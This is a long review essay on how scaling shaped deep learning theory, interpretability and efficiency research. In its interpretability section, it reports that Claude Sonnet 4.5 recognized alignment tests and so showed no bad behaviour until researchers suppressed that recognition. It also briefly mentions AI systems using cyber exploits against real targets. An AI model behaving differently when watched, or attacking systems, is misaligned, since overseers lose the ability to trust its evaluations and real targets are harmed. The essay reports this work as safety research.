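Yang, Hu and colleagues used µP to tune a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They searched for the best settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and copied them to the large one. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model, which then performed about as well as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter version. This comparison somewhat overstates µP's benefit, because the new model also had a different attention design and used more precise arithmetic. In a cleaner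 test on German–English translation, they compared 64 trials on a narrow model with 5 on the full model, using equal compute for each search. The narrow model's settings gave slightly better translations (a median score of 35.33 against 35.00), and copying them without µP made training fail.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many openly documented language models have since used variants of µP. But its experiments suggest that µP works largely for a different reason than the theory gives. µP assumes that an update of a given size relative to the weights has a stronger effect on a layer's output in a wider network, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. In language models of up to a billion parameters, this was true only briefly at the start of training, after which the factor fell to about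 1 at every width. From then on, µP's adjustment makes the updates to wide networks too small. Engineers still got good results because they combined µP with a form of weight decay that cancels the adjustment later in training.

On this account, µP mainly gives training a gentler start. Kosson and colleagues, from Amazon and a Swiss university, could largely replace it by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning. The theory led engineers to a useful method for scaling models but was wrong about most of the training run. The researchers found the error by studying language models under practical conditions, so scaling helped correct the theory.

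### Trial and error as a substitute

Developers can also find good settings without any theory. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models with different settings, using nearly a million hours on graphics processors. They fitted this rule for the best learning rate, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}\,D^{0.307}$$

Under Li and colleagues' rules, a model with ten times the parameters should have about a fifth of the learning rate, and a model trained on ten times the data should have double. On a billion-parameter model held back as a test, their rules for the learning rate and batch size (the amount of data per step) came within 0.09% of the best loss found by exhaustive search. The rules also cover the amount of data and the batch size, for which they say µP gives no guidance. They say the project cost over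 $1 million, which a large developer can afford.

Researchers still use this approach. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) describes similar searches on models of 100 and 500 million parameters. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) predicts the loss without a formula, by fitting a model to the records of earlier training runs.

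Scaling thus creates demand for theory but also supplies a substitute for it. µP was valuable because large training runs are expensive, but the industry also has enough compute to find many of the answers by searching. Companies want theory that saves them a search more than they want an explanation of why networks generalize at all, since engineers can measure whether they do.

### Puzzles that fit on a small computer

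Some theoretical effort may also go to the wrong questions. Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar examine three popular puzzles in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. In double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets bigger. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts getting new examples right. The lottery ticket hypothesis says that a large random network contains a small one that could learn the task equally well by itself.

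They argue that such puzzles rarely matter in practice, pointing out that ordinary regularization generally removes double descent, that grokking appears mostly on small artificial datasets, and that nobody has a practical way to find the winning tickets before training. Yet the three original papers had 7,272 citations by June 2025, and 389 papers at the three main machine learning conferences of 2024, about 4% of those accepted, mentioned at least one of the puzzles, though a mention may be only a passing reference.

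Jeffares and van der Schaar show how easy it is to invent an explanation by "explaining" both double descent and grokking with the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters. The count tracks test error well but is useless for anything else. They still want researchers to study these puzzles. Double descent made theorists reconsider whether memorizing is always harmful, and grokking led to better ways of measuring gradual progress during training. They advise using such phenomena to test general theories. One objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanations will prove useful. They reply that a rough guess is still better than chance.

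They note that these puzzles appeal to people partly because they can be studied on very modest computers. Scaling may therefore have pushed theorists without much compute toward questions that matter little for large models, which would harm understanding without reducing the number of theory papers. But small experiments can still be informative. Nagarajan and Kolter needed only small networks and handwritten digits to show that a whole family of generalization bounds grew with more training data, even as test error fell.

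## Interpretability: growth alongside larger models

Theorists can learn a lot from small networks, but interpretability researchers want to explain the models that people use, and those keep getting bigger. Their field has grown at the main machine learning conferences over the same years, so scaling has not prevented them from publishing. It may still have made their work harder, because newer models are more complicated and companies replace them before anyone has finished studying them. But the newest models can also do some of the analysis, which may have made the work easier.

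### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron in a language model multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers that each layer of the model reads and updates. For example, a neuron that activates on mentions of skiing and Denver might make the word "Colorado" more likely.

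A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being written in French. Interpretability would be fairly easy if every neuron represented one feature, but many seem not to. In InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated features.

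The usual explanation is superposition. According to Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, models use it to make the most of their limited capacity. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 numbers and each feature is a direction in that space, meaning a particular pattern across the numbers. Only 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so that no feature disturbs the reading of another. If the directions may overlap slightly, there is room for far more. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which here is 0.016. When $k$ other features are active with strength 1, the error in reading one feature is roughly

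$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

With 40 other features active, the error is about 0.1, which is small compared with an active feature's reading of 1. With 100,000 active, the error would be about 5, making the reading useless. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This is plausible, since a sentence about tax law rarely involves skiing. On this theory, the neuron that responds to cats and cars need not reflect any connection between them, because the network could have paired cats with almost anything that rarely appears alongside them.

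### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. For a list of numbers $x$ from the model, it works out how active each entry is, $f_i \ge 0$, and rebuilds $x$ by adding up the entries' directions $d_i$, each of length 1. Training minimizes

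$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries but a worse copy. Suppose entry 812 is active almost only on passages about fishing. A researcher would label it "fishing", then artificially increase its value and check whether the model starts writing about fishing.

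A circuit is a set of neurons or features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In InceptionV1, a car neuron has positive connections from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part, so it is most active when an image has windows above wheels. Anthropic (2025) described its approach to language models as the same two steps, finding the features and then working out how they interact.

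The idea that a feature is a direction is in some doubt. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that steered a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found two directions that each steered the model toward a different task when added alone, but toward an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt acknowledges that adding directions often works well in practice, but his results make it risky to assume that a direction has one meaning.

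### Size and legibility

In 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how well people could interpret individual units (neurons or similar components) in nine image models. Participants looked at pictures that strongly activated a unit and pictures that hardly did, then judged which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, people did no better on larger models or on models with more training data. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest ones seemed harder.

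This is decent evidence that scaling a model does not automatically make it easier to interpret. But the models differed in design as well as size, and nine models is a small sample for separating the two effects. The test also covered only what activates individual units, not how units work together, and it did not include language models.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs. The test kept the strongest activations on each token, switched off the rest and allowed the loss to rise by at most 2.9%. The table gives the results for four model families, along with the growth in parameters from the smallest model to the largest.

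| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma against 37.9% in the smallest), but explaining a particular answer requires accounting for the total number involved. A 130-token answer from the largest Gemma would involve about 37 million neuron activations. Scaling can therefore hold back understanding even if it draws no researchers away from interpretability.

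### Results about old models

Companies release new models while researchers are still studying older ones. If a study of the newest model takes $T$ months and a new generation arrives every $g$ months, that model is $T/g$ generations old when the results are published. If new models arrive every six months, a 24-month study ends four generations behind, or more if it began with an older model.

Many interpretability studies start with older models. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), from November 2026, still used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and replaced its parts with dictionaries of features. GPT-2 is a good choice because it is small, public and familiar. Geneticists have studied fruit flies for more than a century for similar reasons, and much of what they learned holds for other animals.

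How much the delay matters depends on what carries over to the next model. Specific findings mostly don't, since knowing which neuron promotes "Colorado" in one model doesn't help anyone find it in the next. Methods carry over much better. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers by measuring how small changes there affect the output. Anthropic introduced the lens on its own closed models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, followed it with an improved version and a demonstration on an open Qwen model. Each model needs a new lens, but computing one takes computer time rather than two years of research. General claims about how networks work carry over better than specific findings but less well than methods, because researchers have to check them again on each generation.

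### DeepMind and Anthropic change course

The most ambitious goal in the field was to reverse-engineer a whole model, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a finished program. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced it had moved away from this goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to pick problems that matter for the safety of future AI, measure their progress on a concrete task and try the simplest methods first.

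The team gave several reasons. More capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally. The team's own ambitious work and that of others had made disappointing progress, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents or reason at length. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may take over its work, so an important part can look unimportant.

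Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them and scored them on how accurately they copied a model's activity, without knowing how much a better score mattered. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The copying errors also showed no sign of going away. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

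Google DeepMind illustrates the new approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in alignment tests had dropped to zero because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by deriving a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracting it from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction. The result was very useful, but it is closer to control than to understanding, since the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognized a test. Other tasks that Google DeepMind recommends do require understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. Such predictions test an explanation better than measuring how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity.

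Disappointing results and fast capability growth explain different parts of the change. The results explain why the team gave up on its main tool, since slower capability growth would not have made the copies more accurate. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already stopped hoping for complete reverse-engineering by July 2025, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him. Capability growth explains the hurry. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful within two to five, in case human-level AI arrives by then. With more time, it could have kept looking for better ways to reverse-engineer models, though its members say they would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away.

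The pressure from capabilities is easier to see at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the company's team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but over the past year had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include incidents in which Claude and other systems used cyber exploits against real targets, and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning. The team still does some basic research.

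Neither announcement mentions losing people to the groups that train larger models. The researchers stayed in interpretability but moved to questions with quicker answers, which could still crowd out explanation within the field. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that when researchers track both understanding and practical results, "the metric one eats the other", so the projects that survive are those that beat simpler methods. That worry is reasonable, but research without such tests can also continue for a long time without explaining much, as DeepMind's experience with autoencoders suggests.

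The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts also had doubts about the practical record, writing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he still could not point to a clear safety success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced a circuit. Testing and adjustment worked without an explanation, much as large searches for training settings can replace µP. Potts is more positive about interpretability as a way to improve models. He credits close study of transformers with better ways of encoding the position of each word, which helped to make very long inputs possible. He argues that scaling up the older method would not have been enough.

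### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to track the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested a great many tiny regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. In the paper's demonstration, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomized copy of BERT, an early language model. They looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and found several. At the usual 5% threshold, checking 200 unrelated patterns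 should produce about ten false hits. A simple classifier could also extract some information about sentiment from the random network, presumably because the words still affect its activity.

A standard statistical correction deals with the chance hits, but incompatible explanations that fit the same network equally well are harder to deal with. If either of two pathways is enough to produce an answer, one team may trace the first and another the second, and both will have evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running every analysis on a randomized copy of the network and counting only effects that are clearly larger in the real one. For classifiers like the one in the demonstration, this eliminated some false findings and made other effects much smaller.

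The growth in interpretability papers is therefore weaker evidence of growing understanding than it looks, since some may describe patterns that an untrained network would also show. Larger models could make this worse, because more parts allow more candidate explanations and more chances to accept a false one. The salmon critique doesn't measure whether false findings have increased with scale.

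### The case for reading neurons directly

The field may also have spent years on a problem that models mostly don't have, as Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a widely read essay from October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition when he was at OpenAI. Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. He also thinks the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

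Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements but the same size and training data. He and his colleagues could interpret almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original, but he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them in the improved version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller ones had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that responded to unrelated things. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 vision study, which found that newer models were no more interpretable than GoogLeNet. However, the methods were very different. That study tested whether participants could predict a unit's reactions, while Cammarata relied largely on expert inspection with better tools.

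He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that start with one idea and expand to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detected were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand 2% to 4%. Because each pole is counted separately, a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative can count as two clean poles. Cammarata warns that the figure also depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.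 For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also becomes weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the models, tools and criteria have all changed since then.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives him some support. It looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not confirm the 90% figure, which describes a neuron's overall role, not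 its contribution in particular cases. The study also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but mostly over neurons for related concepts.

If Cammarata is right, the field turned to sparse autoencoders largely because it misread its early evidence, and the rewards of scaling contributed little to the time lost. Improvements engineers made to help networks learn would even have made those networks easier to interpret.

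### What the critics dispute

Several leading researchers were unimpressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

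Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are less inconsistent than they sound because they measure different things. Someone could know the job of nearly every employee at a company and still have no idea why the company made a particular decision. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. Nanda's reaction fits his team's 2025 account, in which removing superposition would still leave self-repair, long conversations and the use of outside tools as obstacles.

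Superposition may also persist outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Turner and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic. They add that even a perfect list of features would leave the connections between them tangled, because they all pass through the same residual stream. They studied this problem by training a tiny one-layer model, so a solution for large models is probably some way off.

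Goodfire's technical follow-up has drawn more specific objections. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. But they left alone one component that is active on every token, and inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 8%, if that component is included. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results come from and wants tests on nonsense, attempts to bypass safety training and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. These seem like the right tests, because an explanation is most valuable for inputs where nobody already knows what the model will do.

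### Agents that do the analysis

Even if every neuron had one simple function, people could not inspect millions of them by hand. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a description as vague as "sport" would rule out most of it. The repair test is harder and comes closer to showing that the description captures what the neuron does.

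In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for practical tasks. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Agents also let people do interpretability research who otherwise could not. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable to suggest experiments and then run them almost autonomously, extending an Anthropic paper on closed models to open ones. Elie, who is not an interpretability expert, would never have had the time to do it all alone, but concedes that the design may not make sense to an expert.

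Scaling directly aids understanding here, because it produced the AI agents that assist with the research. It could also lead to many spurious findings, since agents can write plausible explanations faster than people can check them. To help catch these, researchers could have the same agents repeat each analysis on a randomized network.

Agents could also shorten the delay between a model's release and its explanation. If they cut a 24-month study to three months while new models kept arriving every six months, the result would describe the current generation. But agents help build the next models too. If they halved both times, a study would take 12 months and a new generation three, so the study would still end four generations behind.

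## Efficiency: doing more with less computing power

In 2019, the best-known complaint about the growing use of compute was that researchers were neglecting efficiency. Yet of the three fields, efficiency should be the last that scaling crowds out, because whoever pays for a large training run saves money directly by making it cheaper. Many efficiency researchers also help to build each new generation of models, while interpretability researchers have to catch up with it.

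### The complaint in 2019

In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) contrasted "Red AI", which gets better results by using massive amounts of computation, with "Green AI", which gets new results without increasing computation. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted each paper's claimed main contribution.

| Conference | Aimed at accuracy | Aimed at efficiency |
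|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 (language) | 90% | 10% |
| CVPR 2019 (computer vision) | 75% | 20% |
| NeurIPS 2018 (machine learning) | 80% | 55%, counted more loosely |

The NeurIPS figure includes papers with theorems about how quickly a method improves with more examples or steps, and these theorems may not save any computing time. The percentages suggest a sample of only 20 papers per conference, so the 10% at ACL would be two papers, and the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 32%. The numbers do show that accuracy came first, but there was no earlier count to show whether attention to efficiency had declined.

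Schwartz and colleagues described the computation needed for a result as proportional to the product of three things: the computation needed to process one example, the number of examples, and the number of experiments needed to find good settings. Most existing efficiency work dealt only with the first, often to make finished models run on phones or in cars. One example Schwartz and colleagues gave of large-scale experimentation was DeepMind's test of 1,500 settings for an older language-model design. In that study, Melis and colleagues found that much of the newer designs' apparent progress came from better tuning. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the study was valuable, and large experiments can evidently expose false explanations as well as raise scores.

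Researchers no longer neglect efficiency. About a fifth of the posters at ICLR 2026 dealt with the efficiency of language models, though that count isn't comparable with the 2019 count because it included papers with other main aims. *Green AI* (2025), a systematic review with the same title as the original paper, reports that researchers still widely cite the 2019 definition. But much of the current interest in efficiency has little to do with the environment.

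### Bigger bills, bigger savings

A method that cuts training costs by 10% saves $1 million on a $10 million run and $10 million on a $100 million run. If finding the method costs $3 million, a developer doing the smaller run would lose money, while one doing the larger run would save more than three times what it spent. Scaling therefore gives developers a reason to look for savings that weren't worth pursuing when models were small. The incentive is stronger for popular models, because small savings on each answer add up.

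Instead of using less compute, the developer can spend the 10% it saves on more training, which gives it about 11% more useful computation for the same money. Used this way, efficiency is another form of scaling, and total energy use may keep rising, which is not what Schwartz and colleagues had in mind.

A company can also keep a cheaper training method secret and collect most of the benefit, which it can't do with an explanation it publishes. Bryan and colleagues' reasoning therefore implies that scaling should favour efficiency over the other two fields. But secrecy prevents outsiders from studying or explaining the method.

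### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

The rival theory is that people economize when they have to. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, is the usual example, because US export controls kept it from getting Nvidia's best chips. It trained its 2024 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

According to DeepSeek's technical reports, V2, released in May 2024, cost 42.5% less to train per token than the lab's previous large model. V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. By the usual formula, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as many, though V3 matched or beat it on most tests in DeepSeek's own report. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.6 million,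 excluding all the earlier research and trial runs.

Some of this work was plainly a response to bad hardware. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, to get the most out of the slow connections. The link to hardware limits is less clear for the 2025 models. R1, from January, was made by training V3's base model to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. An experimental version of V3.2 in September reduced the computation needed for long inputs by processing each token with only a selection of earlier ones. Any company that spends heavily on long conversations would want that, however many chips it owned.

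The history of the mixture of experts also doesn't fit the scarcity theory. Google researchers did much of the work that made the design practical for language models, and Google had plenty of chips. Meta had plenty too, but chose a simpler design for Llama 3.1 that uses every parameter on every token. Scarcity seems to have influenced which savings DeepSeek pursued and how urgently, but companies with no shortage of chips also research efficiency because their computing bills are large. Even DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, far more than most university groups could use.

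### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in what a fixed amount of compute achieves. Researchers usually infer it from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, but the estimated range for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

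A newer estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, $C$, for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. Models of different sizes from the same family share the same methods, so comparing them gives $k$, which averaged 0.168. Among the best models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of

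$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The weak point is $k$, which comes from just three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Separately, they imply yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50 times. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they didn't have the data to test.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did test this on small models. They started with a modern transformer and undid individual improvements to see how much more compute it needed. Few of the improvements cut compute by even half. Multiplying the separate savings together predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, the standard design for text before the transformer, but all the improvements combined reduced compute only 7.9-fold.

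The gap between the two designs widened as the models grew. Suppose, for example, that the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.08}$ with an old method and as $C^{-0.10}$ with a new one, where $C$ is now compute. To match the new method at compute $C$, the old one needs $C^{0.10/0.08} = C^{1.25}$, so the saving grows as $C^{0.25}$. Every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the saving ten times as large, even if neither method improves. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their own measurements to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

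| Change | Estimated saving in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× |
| Balancing model size and data as in Chinchilla | 3.7× |
| Other changes | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. This estimate is a very long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the exact multipliers are sensitive to small errors in the exponents. The estimate also leaves out most of the effect of better data. But the two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25%.

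They conclude that the yearly rate of improvement depends on which model is used as the baseline. If a company trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with more compute, its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year against an LSTM, while the compute saved against an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two.

This matters less over short periods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a company that triples its training compute in a year. The company's new methods cut the compute needed by about 3.3-fold at the new scale and 2.5-fold at the old one. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare recent models in roughly this way. If so, their internal estimates would be only slightly too high.

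Better data also accounts for some of what is called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from switching from GPT-2's model recipe to that of the open model OLMo-2 with the gains from replacing a 2019 collection of web pages with modern ones. Data accounted for most of the improvement, though they warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Modern collections are much larger, and developers filter them more carefully, for example by training a classifier to predict which text will improve a model's performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer for this reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds that several estimates of around threefold or fourfold a year agree only by coincidence, since some concern the cost of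 training a model and others the cost of running it.

### Kaplan's statement and the brute-force premise

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable available, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute.

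The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter discussing the figure in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the very largest models could have used more. But the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic wasn't simply leaving out the compute-intensive last stage of training.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers also show gains that larger pretraining runs can't explain. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning.

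Even if most of AI's progress came from better methods, that progress is hard to separate from the brute-force growth in computing power. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the best methods helped so much largely because compute grew. A laboratory that adopted the transformer but never trained anything bigger would have missed most of its benefit, and might not have noticed that the new design was much better.

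Finding better methods takes compute as well. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), explains that he means experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

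$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Doubling the compute for experiments then speeds up progress by 37% with no extra researchers. The exponents are assumptions, but it makes sense that more compute would help, because researchers have to run experiments to find out whether their methods work. Trying thousands of variants and keeping the best ones, as Li and colleagues did to find good learning rates, is brute force too. So the premise holds, except that much of the brute force goes into choosing a method before the final training run begins.

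Scaling may also have influenced which methods researchers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* describes an extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute. With $A$ and $T$ both at 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 20 changes nothing until compute rises too. One explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' results is that good algorithms are simply like this. Another, which the paper raises, is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up at the time. With a fixed supply of compute they might have found methods that helped small models more. That would be crowding out within efficiency research, and it would have hurt university laboratories most. Nobody has shown that such methods exist, however.

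### Hooker's slow death of scaling

Sara Hooker, whose "hardware lottery" describes how ideas win by suiting the available machines, thinks the field has relied too much on size. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. For example, she notes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss but not what a model will be able to do.

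Her size comparisons are weaker evidence against scaling than they look, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 38 × 10²³. That is about a fivefold reduction in compute, which is impressive for models released seven months apart but much less than the difference in size suggests. Small models improved partly because developers scaled up their training data. Llama-3 8B took nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM 176B, which saw only about 366 billion tokens.

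The evidence from 2026 supports Hooker's claim that compute is a poor guide to performance. Most of the new Claude models used less compute than outsiders had assumed, and o3 beat a model with a better pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which fits Hooker's view that developers have other ways to make progress.

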